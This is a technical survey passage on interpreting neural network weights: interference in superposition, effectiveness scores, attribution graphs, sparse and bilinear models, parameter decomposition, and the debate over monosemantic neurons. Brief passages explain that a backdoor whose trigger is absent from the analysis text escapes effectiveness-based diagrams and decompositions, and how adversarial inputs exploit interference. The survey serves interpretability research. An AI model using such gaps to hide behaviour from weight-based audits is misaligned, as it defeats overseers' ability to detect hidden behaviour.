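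The interference can be as large as the real weights. A network that has to fit two features into one dimension stores them as 1 and −1, which makes the virtual weight between them −1. Shi and colleagues note that a ReLU can still recover both features almost perfectly if they are rare enough, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

### What counts as interference

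In an informal note that asks readers to treat it like preliminary results at a lab meeting, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reinterpret such networks as simple circuits squeezed into too few dimensions. They consider two definitions of interference:

- **The difference from an ideal network.** Imagine a larger network with enough dimensions for every feature. Interference is whatever we have to add to its weights to get the ones we observe, so a single weight can be partly real and partly interference.
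- **The effect on the loss.** Set one virtual weight to zero and measure how the network's error changes. If the error doesn't rise, the whole weight is interference.

The definitions can give different results, as in the pentagon. The ideal weight from A to B is 0, so the actual weight of 0.31 is pure interference by the first definition. But when A and B are both active, removing it would lower B's output from the correct value of 1 to 0.69. When A and C are active, removing it would eliminate the false output for B. If the two pairs are equally common, these changes in squared error cancel out. If A and B usually occur together, the weight is useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that networks can use such correlations by arranging their features so that much of the interference reinforces the signal.

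Shared weights pose another difficulty for the idea of an ideal network. Suppose a circuit has to double two features, and the network stores them as opposites in one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both. That weight corresponds in full to each of two connections in the larger, ideal network, so we can't treat it as the sum of their separate weights.

In a more realistic toy model, Olah and colleagues trained a network to imitate a sparse circuit with 128 inputs and 128 outputs through a layer of only 16 dimensions. The circuit was designed to have about 205 real connections out of a possible 16,384. After training, the real weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. Training the same network twice can help distinguish them, because real weights tend to be large both times, while interference weights depend more on the random starting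 point.

Testing each weight by removing it is practical only in small networks, since ten million features form 10¹⁴ pairs. Olah and colleagues therefore compared scores that take less computation, based on a weight's size, on how often its two features are active together, or on both. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the toy model and found a much better way to rank its weights, though they had to keep the compressing matrix fixed to get the same behaviour. Their method repeatedly picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring weights, and adjusts the scores to reduce the network's error. Keeping only the best-ranked weights gave a lower error than keeping all of them, as one would expect if some of the others were harmful.

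### The largest weight from "IN"

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for the same thing in a trained transformer. The model has one layer with four heads and 1,024 neurons, a residual stream 256 numbers wide, and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They left out normalization and biases so that matrix products would describe the model's paths exactly. Because neurons are often polysemantic, they replaced the MLP with a transcoder that has 4,096 features, and added the transcoder's error back in to keep the output the same. They then multiplied out all the virtual weights.

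| From | To | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token or position | Next-token score | 21 million |
| Token or position | Feature | 21 million |
| Feature | Next-token score | 17 million |
| Token or position, through a head | Next-token score | 84 million |
| Token or position, through a head | Feature | 84 million |
| Querying token or position | Token or position it attends to | 105 million |

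This expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million virtual weights.

The training text includes academic titles in capital letters, and the model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". Of the model's three paths to the output, the direct path gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". "E" is the only token that scores fairly high on all three.

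The largest direct weight from "IN" points to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so predicting it there can only increase the training loss. The weight connects one token directly to another, so a mislabelled feature can't explain it. Chance alone can produce large overlaps in a space of only 256 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.06 in magnitude, but the largest of 4,096 random cosines will usually exceed 0.2.

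### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Two measurements separate "utions" from useful weights. Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the model's predictions, whether good or bad. Turner and colleagues define it as

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)],

where a lists the amounts that the weight adds to the scores of all possible next tokens. Var_p(a) is the variance of these amounts when each token counts in proportion to its predicted probability p, and E is the average over the training text. This approximates how much the predictions would change without the weight. For a weight w that feeds only one next-token score, the formula becomes

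effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)],

where s is the activation of the source (1 or 0 for a token) and p is the probability of the target.

A large weight can therefore have almost no effect. Suppose one weight from "IN" is 4, but other paths keep its target's probability at one in a million. Whenever "IN" occurs, the weight contributes ½ × 16 × 0.000001 = 0.000008. A weight of 1 to a target with probability 0.3 contributes ½ × 1 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.105, about 13,000 times as much.

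Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is set to zero. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. In the example with a weight of 1 and a probability of 0.3, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.79 nats when its target is the correct token and lowers it by 0.21 nats when it isn't. If the target is correct 30% of the time, the helpfulness is 0.3 × 0.79 − 0.7 × 0.21 ≈ 0.09. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful because "utions" is never the correct token after "IN".

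Measuring helpfulness takes a lot of text, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens for their random samples. Effectiveness is easier to compute, and they computed it for every weight in the model. The weight for "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other capital letters and word endings that fit.

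### When the largest weights are useful

Large weights are sometimes informative. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights raise the scores of the Chinese full stop and of the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens like "European". These weights are helpful, and sorting them by effectiveness instead of size changes little. Someone who looked at this feature first might conclude that weights can be interpreted by size alone.

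One feature is for the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights are misleading because they relate to Arabic script. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic ones down the list but leaves some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

Large weights can also cancel each other out. A feature that activates on line breaks in computer code gets its largest positive weights from positions in the text, but position also reaches it through the attention heads, with almost exactly the opposite effect. Together, these effects are nearly constant and supply at most about 30% of what the feature needs to activate, so the weights overstate how much it depends on position. The signal that activates it comes from surrounding code, through attention. Strong negative weights from spaces and similar tokens stop that signal from activating the feature in the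 wrong place. These negative weights rank near the top by effectiveness, along with the small positive weight from the line break itself.

### Many weights can go, but too many remain

To test the scores on the whole model, Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, which means the probability of the correct token fell by about 1% on average. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats. This order worked far better than removing the smallest weights first. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. In each of the six groups, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

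The remaining 15% of the 331 million weights is still about 50 million, too many to read. Removing 99% left about as many weights as the original model has parameters, but badly damaged the model's predictions. A better score probably wouldn't solve the problem, because in a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, and tens of percent still did after Turner and colleagues excluded weights whose average might be positive only by chance.

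Most of those weights help very little. The top 2.43% of the sample accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness, and the top 13.6% accounted for 99%. Both figures come from removing weights one at a time, and removing many at once may have a different effect.

Turner and colleagues therefore think that the units are wrong. If the model groups tokens by language or part of speech, a few connections between those groups might replace thousands of connections between individual tokens. Their transcoder also has several polysemantic features. Some other set of units might make nearly all the weights in this model removable, but nobody has found one.

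### From global weights to single prompts

Researchers at Anthropic suspected interference long before they measured it in a transformer. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding it was the main reason they began to study attribution graphs, which show how features influence each other on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build such a graph in four steps:

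1. They replace the model's MLPs with a transcoder whose features can write to all later layers, and add corrections so that the output on this prompt is exactly the same.
2. They run the prompt and freeze the attention patterns and normalization at their observed values, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear.
3. They draw an edge between each pair of active features. Its strength is the source's activation times the total weight of the direct paths to the target, including paths through attention heads.
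4. They remove the parts that contribute least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and tokens while explaining only 20% less of the behaviour.

Interference from inactive features disappears in the third step, because any weight times an activation of zero is zero. Only around a hundred of the millions of features are active at each token, so the graph leaves out nearly all the virtual weights. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", for example, the graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, which together produce "DAG".

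The graph describes only one prompt, so it lacks the generality that makes weights attractive to study. Because the attention patterns are frozen, it also doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier, but not that an induction head attended to "Sally" because it had followed "Aunt".

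### Weighting connections by joint activity

Ameisen and colleagues also tried to recover a general picture from the virtual weights. In an 18-layer model, they looked at a feature that prepares the model to name a game and found that many of its strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games. In a larger sample of features, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights (beyond the 99.9999th percentile) connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

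Their remedy is to multiply each virtual weight V by a number that reflects how the source feature s and the target feature t are active together. They use two versions:

expected residual attribution (ERA) = V × E[a_s, counted only where a_t > 0]

target-weighted ERA (TWERA) = V × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t].

Here a_s and a_t are the two activations and E is an average over many tokens. TWERA gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active, because weak activations are often polysemantic. Three made-up connections illustrate the scores. In the second, the source has an activation of 2 and the target an activation of 4 on a tenth of all tokens, and the target is inactive on the rest.

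| Connection | V | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The features are never active together | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The features are active together on 10% of tokens | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| The source always keeps the target inactive | −5 | 0 | 0 |

For the game feature, sorting by TWERA kept sensible connections, such as one to a feature for ultimate frisbee, and removed many unrelated ones. The last row of the table shows a weakness that Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. A connection that suppresses its target perfectly gets a score of zero, just like one that is never used. TWERA can also rank an extremely small virtual weight near the top if its features are often active together, so it does more than filter out interference. *Circuit Insights* objects that the result depends on the dataset, so the method is not fully weight-based.

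Their other approach is to narrow the analysis to one subject, in this case addition. They kept only features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 problems and left the virtual weights between them unchanged. Most of the remaining connections made sense, such as those from features for adding 6 and 9 to features for answers that end in 5.

Both approaches, like effectiveness and helpfulness, use data to decide which weights to look at. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is the same whatever text the model reads. It is useless for English and computer code, but it would be useful for documents that contained "INutions" often enough. In terms of the three grades of dependence in the first section, a table of raw virtual weights depends only on the parameters, while a table of the weights that matter also depends on a set of inputs. If those inputs are unrepresentative, the table can leave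 out weights that matter for other text.

### Weights that matter on unusual inputs

Omitting a weight from a visualization doesn't remove it from the model, and it may still affect the output on an unusual input. The best-studied cases are adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network err, although a person would still judge them correctly. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that interference makes them possible. Suppose a hundred features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05. Raising all of them by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the target, although no single change is noticeable. A bias can cancel the interference that ordinary data produces, but an attacker can choose changes that produce more than the bias cancels.

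Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to fool, and training them to resist attacks reduced their superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they could test only the second effect, and they estimated superposition indirectly, from how well a sparse autoencoder reconstructed the activations. The activations of versions trained to resist attacks were easier to reconstruct, which fits the theory but is weaker evidence than the toy network results.

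Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the attacks from the weights. In their toy classifiers, the best attack changes each input in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with the difference between the two classes' directions. Attacks found by gradient ascent closely matched this prediction, with an average cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with about 0 for random changes. As networks' feature directions became more alike, the share of attacks on one network that also worked on another rose from 5% to 98%. They also found the predicted pattern in image transformers, with the clearest test in versions that had an artificially narrow layer. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

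Whether to ignore interference weights therefore depends on the purpose. They make it harder to describe what a network has learned to do, but a guarantee that covers every input has to include them. Olah and colleagues think that research on alignment, meaning whether a model has the goals its developers intended, can probably leave them out, but they are not fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny.

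A diagram of the effective weights would omit a backdoor if its trigger never occurs in the text used to compute effectiveness. A feature that detects only that trigger has an activation s of 0 throughout the text, so every weight from it to a next-token score has an effectiveness of exactly zero.

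## Networks and parts whose weights can be read

Because features share dimensions, even a tiny language model has hundreds of millions of virtual weights, many of them useless. Researchers have tried to get around this by training networks that use few weights and by splitting an existing network's weights into parts that each do one job. Since October 2026, they have also debated whether ordinary neurons mix unrelated features as much as most of the field believed.

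### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the fraction to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with only a few connections can't spread a concept over many dimensions of the residual stream, so it is more likely to have a simple role.

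To test this, they wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still gave good answers when they froze every other part of the model at its average activation. These circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in a dense model (one whose weights are almost all non-zero) that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit made the model's answers much worse.

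The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections, few enough to read completely. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output in its keys and the second neuron's output in its values. It therefore attends to the opening mark and copies that mark's type to the end of the string.

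As a made-up example, suppose the first neuron outputs 1 for either mark and 0 for any other token, the second outputs 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 otherwise, and the last token's query multiplies the key by 5. In a text with one quotation mark and four other tokens, the mark gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 4) ≈ 0.97 of the attention. The head then writes 0.97 if the mark was double and −0.97 if it was single, but the attention map would be the same in both cases.

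Gao and colleagues used the sparse model's circuit for closing brackets to predict that the model would fail on long nested lists, which nobody had tried. The prediction was correct. The model must close a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. One head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for two. The average shrinks as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 20 give 0.1, the same as one among 10. Long nested lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Putting unmatched brackets in a comment before an ordinary list caused the opposite error in the sparse model, which closed the list with two brackets.

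Most of the model is harder to read than this. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the task uses nine. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283, and parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their simplified account have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without examples of the task. They chose the three circuits they interpreted because these looked simple, and each still took a researcher about a day.

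A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

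To get around this, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. In one test, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit to a signal for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

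### Small circuits that may mislead

Drori's *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) warns that a readable circuit may not describe what the full model does. Researchers find such a circuit by searching for any small set of parts that gives the right answers, and the full model may get the same answers differently.

Suppose three paths in a model change its preference for the correct quotation mark by +3, +3 and −4, for a total of +2, and each contributes nothing when frozen at its average. A circuit containing only the first path gives +3, so it does the task. Deleting that path from the full model leaves −1, so the model fails. The circuit passes both tests, yet a diagram of it would omit a second path that raises the preference just as much and a third that lowers it.

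Gao and colleagues accept that freezing parts at their averages is an imperfect test. They say full confidence would require some version of causal scrubbing, a stricter method in which researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs. If the explanation is right, these swaps should make no difference.

### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may matter in others. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) look for descriptions of single weights that hold across all the text a model was made for. They set a weight to zero, find the tokens where this changes the model's predictions most, and show the passages containing them to a language model, which writes a short Python rule for when the weight matters.

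They then test the rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, and again only where it doesn't. A rule passes if the first run recovers at least 75% of the lost performance and the second at most 25%. It may apply to no more than half of all tokens, because otherwise a rule that applies to every token would pass. One weight in the sparse Python model matters when the current token is "import" or "from". Restoring it only on those two tokens recovered all of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered none.

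Their main results compare the Python model with Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model, and with two models that Drori trained on simple stories, one sparse and one dense. The percentages are shares of the non-zero MLP weights they sampled.

| Model | Rule passed on one new sample of text | Rule passed reliably over ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
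| Dense, stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column is the reliable one because most of the dense models' apparent successes came from a lucky choice of text. The paper's abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12 to 31%. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

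Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but they count weights that are zero as explained. If 99% of the weights are zero and 15% of the others pass, then 99.15% of all weights have an explanation, although 85% of the nonzero weights still lack one. The pass rate is higher, about a quarter, among the weights whose removal does the most damage. Dense models have hardly any weights with such large effects, probably because they spread the same work over many more connections, so a test of single weights is poorly suited to them.

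Where the method works, it can give more detail than a label for a whole neuron. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine non-zero incoming weights. The rules for these weights distinguish numbers with one, two and three digits. But most rules depend on only one token or its immediate neighbours, so a weight that matters only inside an open string would fail the test even if its role were simple. A rule also describes when a weight matters, but not what effect it has. Finding the rule requires running the model on text, so a picture of weights labelled this way depends on the text used, unlike a picture of the weights alone.

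### Layers without an activation function

Even sparse weights feed into a non-linear function, which is what made the virtual weight in the |x| network misleading. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) removed that obstacle by changing the neuron. In many recent language models, including Llama and Qwen, each MLP neuron has two sets of incoming weights, w and v. It computes two totals, passes one of them through a smooth non-linear function and multiplies the results. A bilinear layer leaves out the function, so the activation is simply

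(w · x)(v · x).

Pearce and colleagues report that networks with such layers still perform competitively.

This activation isn't linear, but we can write it exactly as a table of weights on pairs of inputs. Suppose x₁ represents "not" and x₂ represents "good", with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The activation is then x₁x₂, which is zero unless both words are present. As a matrix product it is

x₁x₂ = xᵀBx, with B = [[0, 0.5], [0.5, 0]].

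B describes the neuron exactly on every possible input. To find out what raises the score of one class in an image classifier, we multiply each neuron's table by its outgoing weight to that class and add the results into a single table.

A table for thousands of pixels is too big to read directly, so Pearce and colleagues use its eigenvectors. The small table above has two, in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), and they give

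x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

For the input (3, 1), this is 4 − 1 = 3, as it should be. In an image classifier, each eigenvector is a pattern of pixels, which we can draw like a first-layer filter. The pattern raises the class's score if its eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative. Pearce and colleagues found that a few interpretable eigenvectors captured much of the structure in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. They also used the weights alone to design adversarial examples, detect overfitting and identify circuits in a small language model.

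The drawings are slightly ambiguous because squaring gives a pattern and its negative the same effect. Like singular vectors, the eigenvectors of such a table are always at right angles to one another, even if the network's features are not. Depth is a bigger problem. With 768 inputs, the table for one output of one layer has 589,824 entries. Two layers in a row multiply four inputs at a time, which takes about 350 billion entries for each output. A transformer with bilinear layers still has the softmax in its attention heads. A developer also has to choose bilinear layers before training.

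### Splitting trained weights into parts

Parameter decomposition expresses an existing network's weights as a sum of parts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. The parts should add up to the original weights (faithfulness), and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input (minimality). Each part should also involve as little machinery as possible (simplicity), which APD measures roughly by rank, the number of independent input directions that affect a matrix's output.

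The pentagon network from the previous section shows why all three are necessary. Its matrix W has two rows and five columns, one for each feature. If A's column is (1, 0), B's column is about (0.31, 0.95). Here are three ways to split W.

| Split | Do the parts add up to W? | Parts needed when only B is active | Rank of each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole matrix as one part | Yes | 1 | 2 |
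| One part for each entry | Yes | 2 | At most 1 |
| One part for each column | Yes | 1 | 1 |

Splitting the matrix by columns gives one part per feature. This split does well on both simplicity, which counts against keeping the matrix whole, and minimality, which counts against splitting it into single entries. Singular value decomposition could not find this split, because it returns at most two parts for a matrix with two rows.

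APD has to discover such a split without knowing the features. It begins with random parts and repeats four steps:

1. It adds up the parts and measures how far the sum is from W.
2. It runs the network on an input and uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to the output.
3. It keeps only the parts that contributed most, runs the network again with their sum, and measures how much the output changed.
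4. It adjusts the parts to reduce both differences, along with a penalty that approximates the rank of the parts it kept.

The network's own weights never change. With the column split, suppose B is active at strength 1 and every bias is −0.31, as before. The full network outputs 0.69 for B and 0 for everything else. B's part alone gives the same output, because the omitted parts only produced interference that the bias and the ReLU removed.

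When A and C are active together, however, the full network mistakenly outputs 0.31 for B, which is absent. Using only the parts for A and C gives 0 for all five features, so reproducing the network's output also requires B's part. A method that has to match the network, including its mistakes, can't ignore interference that reaches the output.

APD recovered the right parts in several toy networks, including some with superposition and some that spread a computation over more than one layer. APD was hard to scale, partly because every part is as large as the whole network. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published in June 2025, builds each weight matrix from rank-one pieces instead. A small auxiliary network estimates how important each piece is for a given input, from 0 to 1. SPD then weakens the pieces by random amounts and requires the output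 to stay the same. The lower a piece's importance, the more SPD can weaken it, from not at all at 1 to complete removal at 0.

In the pentagon with only B active, B's piece stays at full strength and SPD might multiply the others by 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0. B's output is still 0.69 and the rest are still 0, so the other four pieces are unnecessary on this input. The random factors make it harder for a piece to pass as unnecessary just because its effect cancels out when others are missing. Bushnaq and colleagues found SPD less sensitive to its settings than APD, and used it on slightly larger and more complex toy models. In 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extended this work to a small language model with a successor to SPD called VPD.

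Once the procedure has finished, the parts are fixed, and a drawing of them does not change with later inputs. But the procedure finds the parts by running the network on inputs. If A and B always occurred together in those inputs, the procedure would be unlikely to give them separate parts. If a backdoor's trigger never occurred in them, nothing would cause the procedure to isolate the backdoor's weights in a part of their own. Faithfulness would still keep those weights somewhere in the sum, which is an advantage over a diagram that drops every ineffective weight.

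Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also worry that a learned decomposition may reflect its own training objective instead of the model's computation. Sparse autoencoders face a similar objection. Parameter decomposition partly addresses the concern, because its parts must add up to the model's weights and reproduce the model's output, but several different decompositions could still meet both requirements. This is one reason the two prefer to work with the raw weights of sparse models.

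### The dispute over ordinary neurons

All these methods assume that an ordinary network's neurons are a poor place to start. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) challenged this assumption. Its claim matters for weights because a weight between two neurons is only as readable as the neurons it connects.

The essay's best evidence concerns InceptionV1's car detector, which seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron recovers the car signal from that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after he retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping the same size and training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones represented broader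 concepts, such as many kinds of car in one neuron, rather than packing unrelated things together.

Cammarata thinks that most remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Other neurons only look mixed. thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of one that responded to "pr", to some Bengali and to web addresses full of apparently random characters. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words.

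The evidence for language models is more limited. Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B's neurons, again counting positive and negative activations separately, found that roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. For strong activations in the small samples he examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. These are judgements about activations on a chosen collection of text, so they support reading weights only indirectly, by suggesting that the labels at both ends of a connection may be correct.

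Tigges and colleagues, whose paper is the essay's technical companion, set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero on every run, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also traced what activates each neuron and which later parts use its output, and grouped these connections into distinct roles. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were polysemantic, with no dominant role.

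They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and gave the descriptions to another model, which predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. The comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a similar subject. A harder test replaced a neuron's activations with ones predicted from its description. Where the neuron was strongly active, the predicted activations reversed 73% of the restorable damage from removing it. The descriptions were also used to help write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which suggests that they capture more than the examples they came from.

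The outgoing weights provide evidence that depends less on any collection of text. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's outgoing weight vector keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. In their companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons chosen by what activates them and what they write detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

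### What the critics dispute

Neel Nanda's main objection is that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thought several of its examples still looked polysemantic, and called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. The definition matters for weights because, even if a shared history explains why one neuron handles both "iy" and "do it yourself", someone reading its outgoing weights still has to work out which of them serve spelling and which serve home repairs. Even for the cat and car neuron, finding a common shape does not settle whether it has a single meaning. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which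 have the V shape in common.

Tigges and colleagues' approach answers part of this objection, because it counts the roles a neuron plays in circuits and doesn't require one word to describe everything that activates it. It doesn't answer the complaint about data in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, where testingthewaters (2026) accepts much of the work but points out that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had foreseen. A description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary text may not do so in those situations. Weak activations raise a similar problem. Removing them does little harm on average, but an average over ordinary text is weak evidence about a rare input on which many weak activations add up.

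Other critics think the essay changes little in practice. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. That can be true even if most neurons have clear labels, because the labels don't describe the connections between neurons. Two neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 small, with 3,072 neurons each, have about 9.4 million pairs of neurons between them, and the attention heads add further paths.
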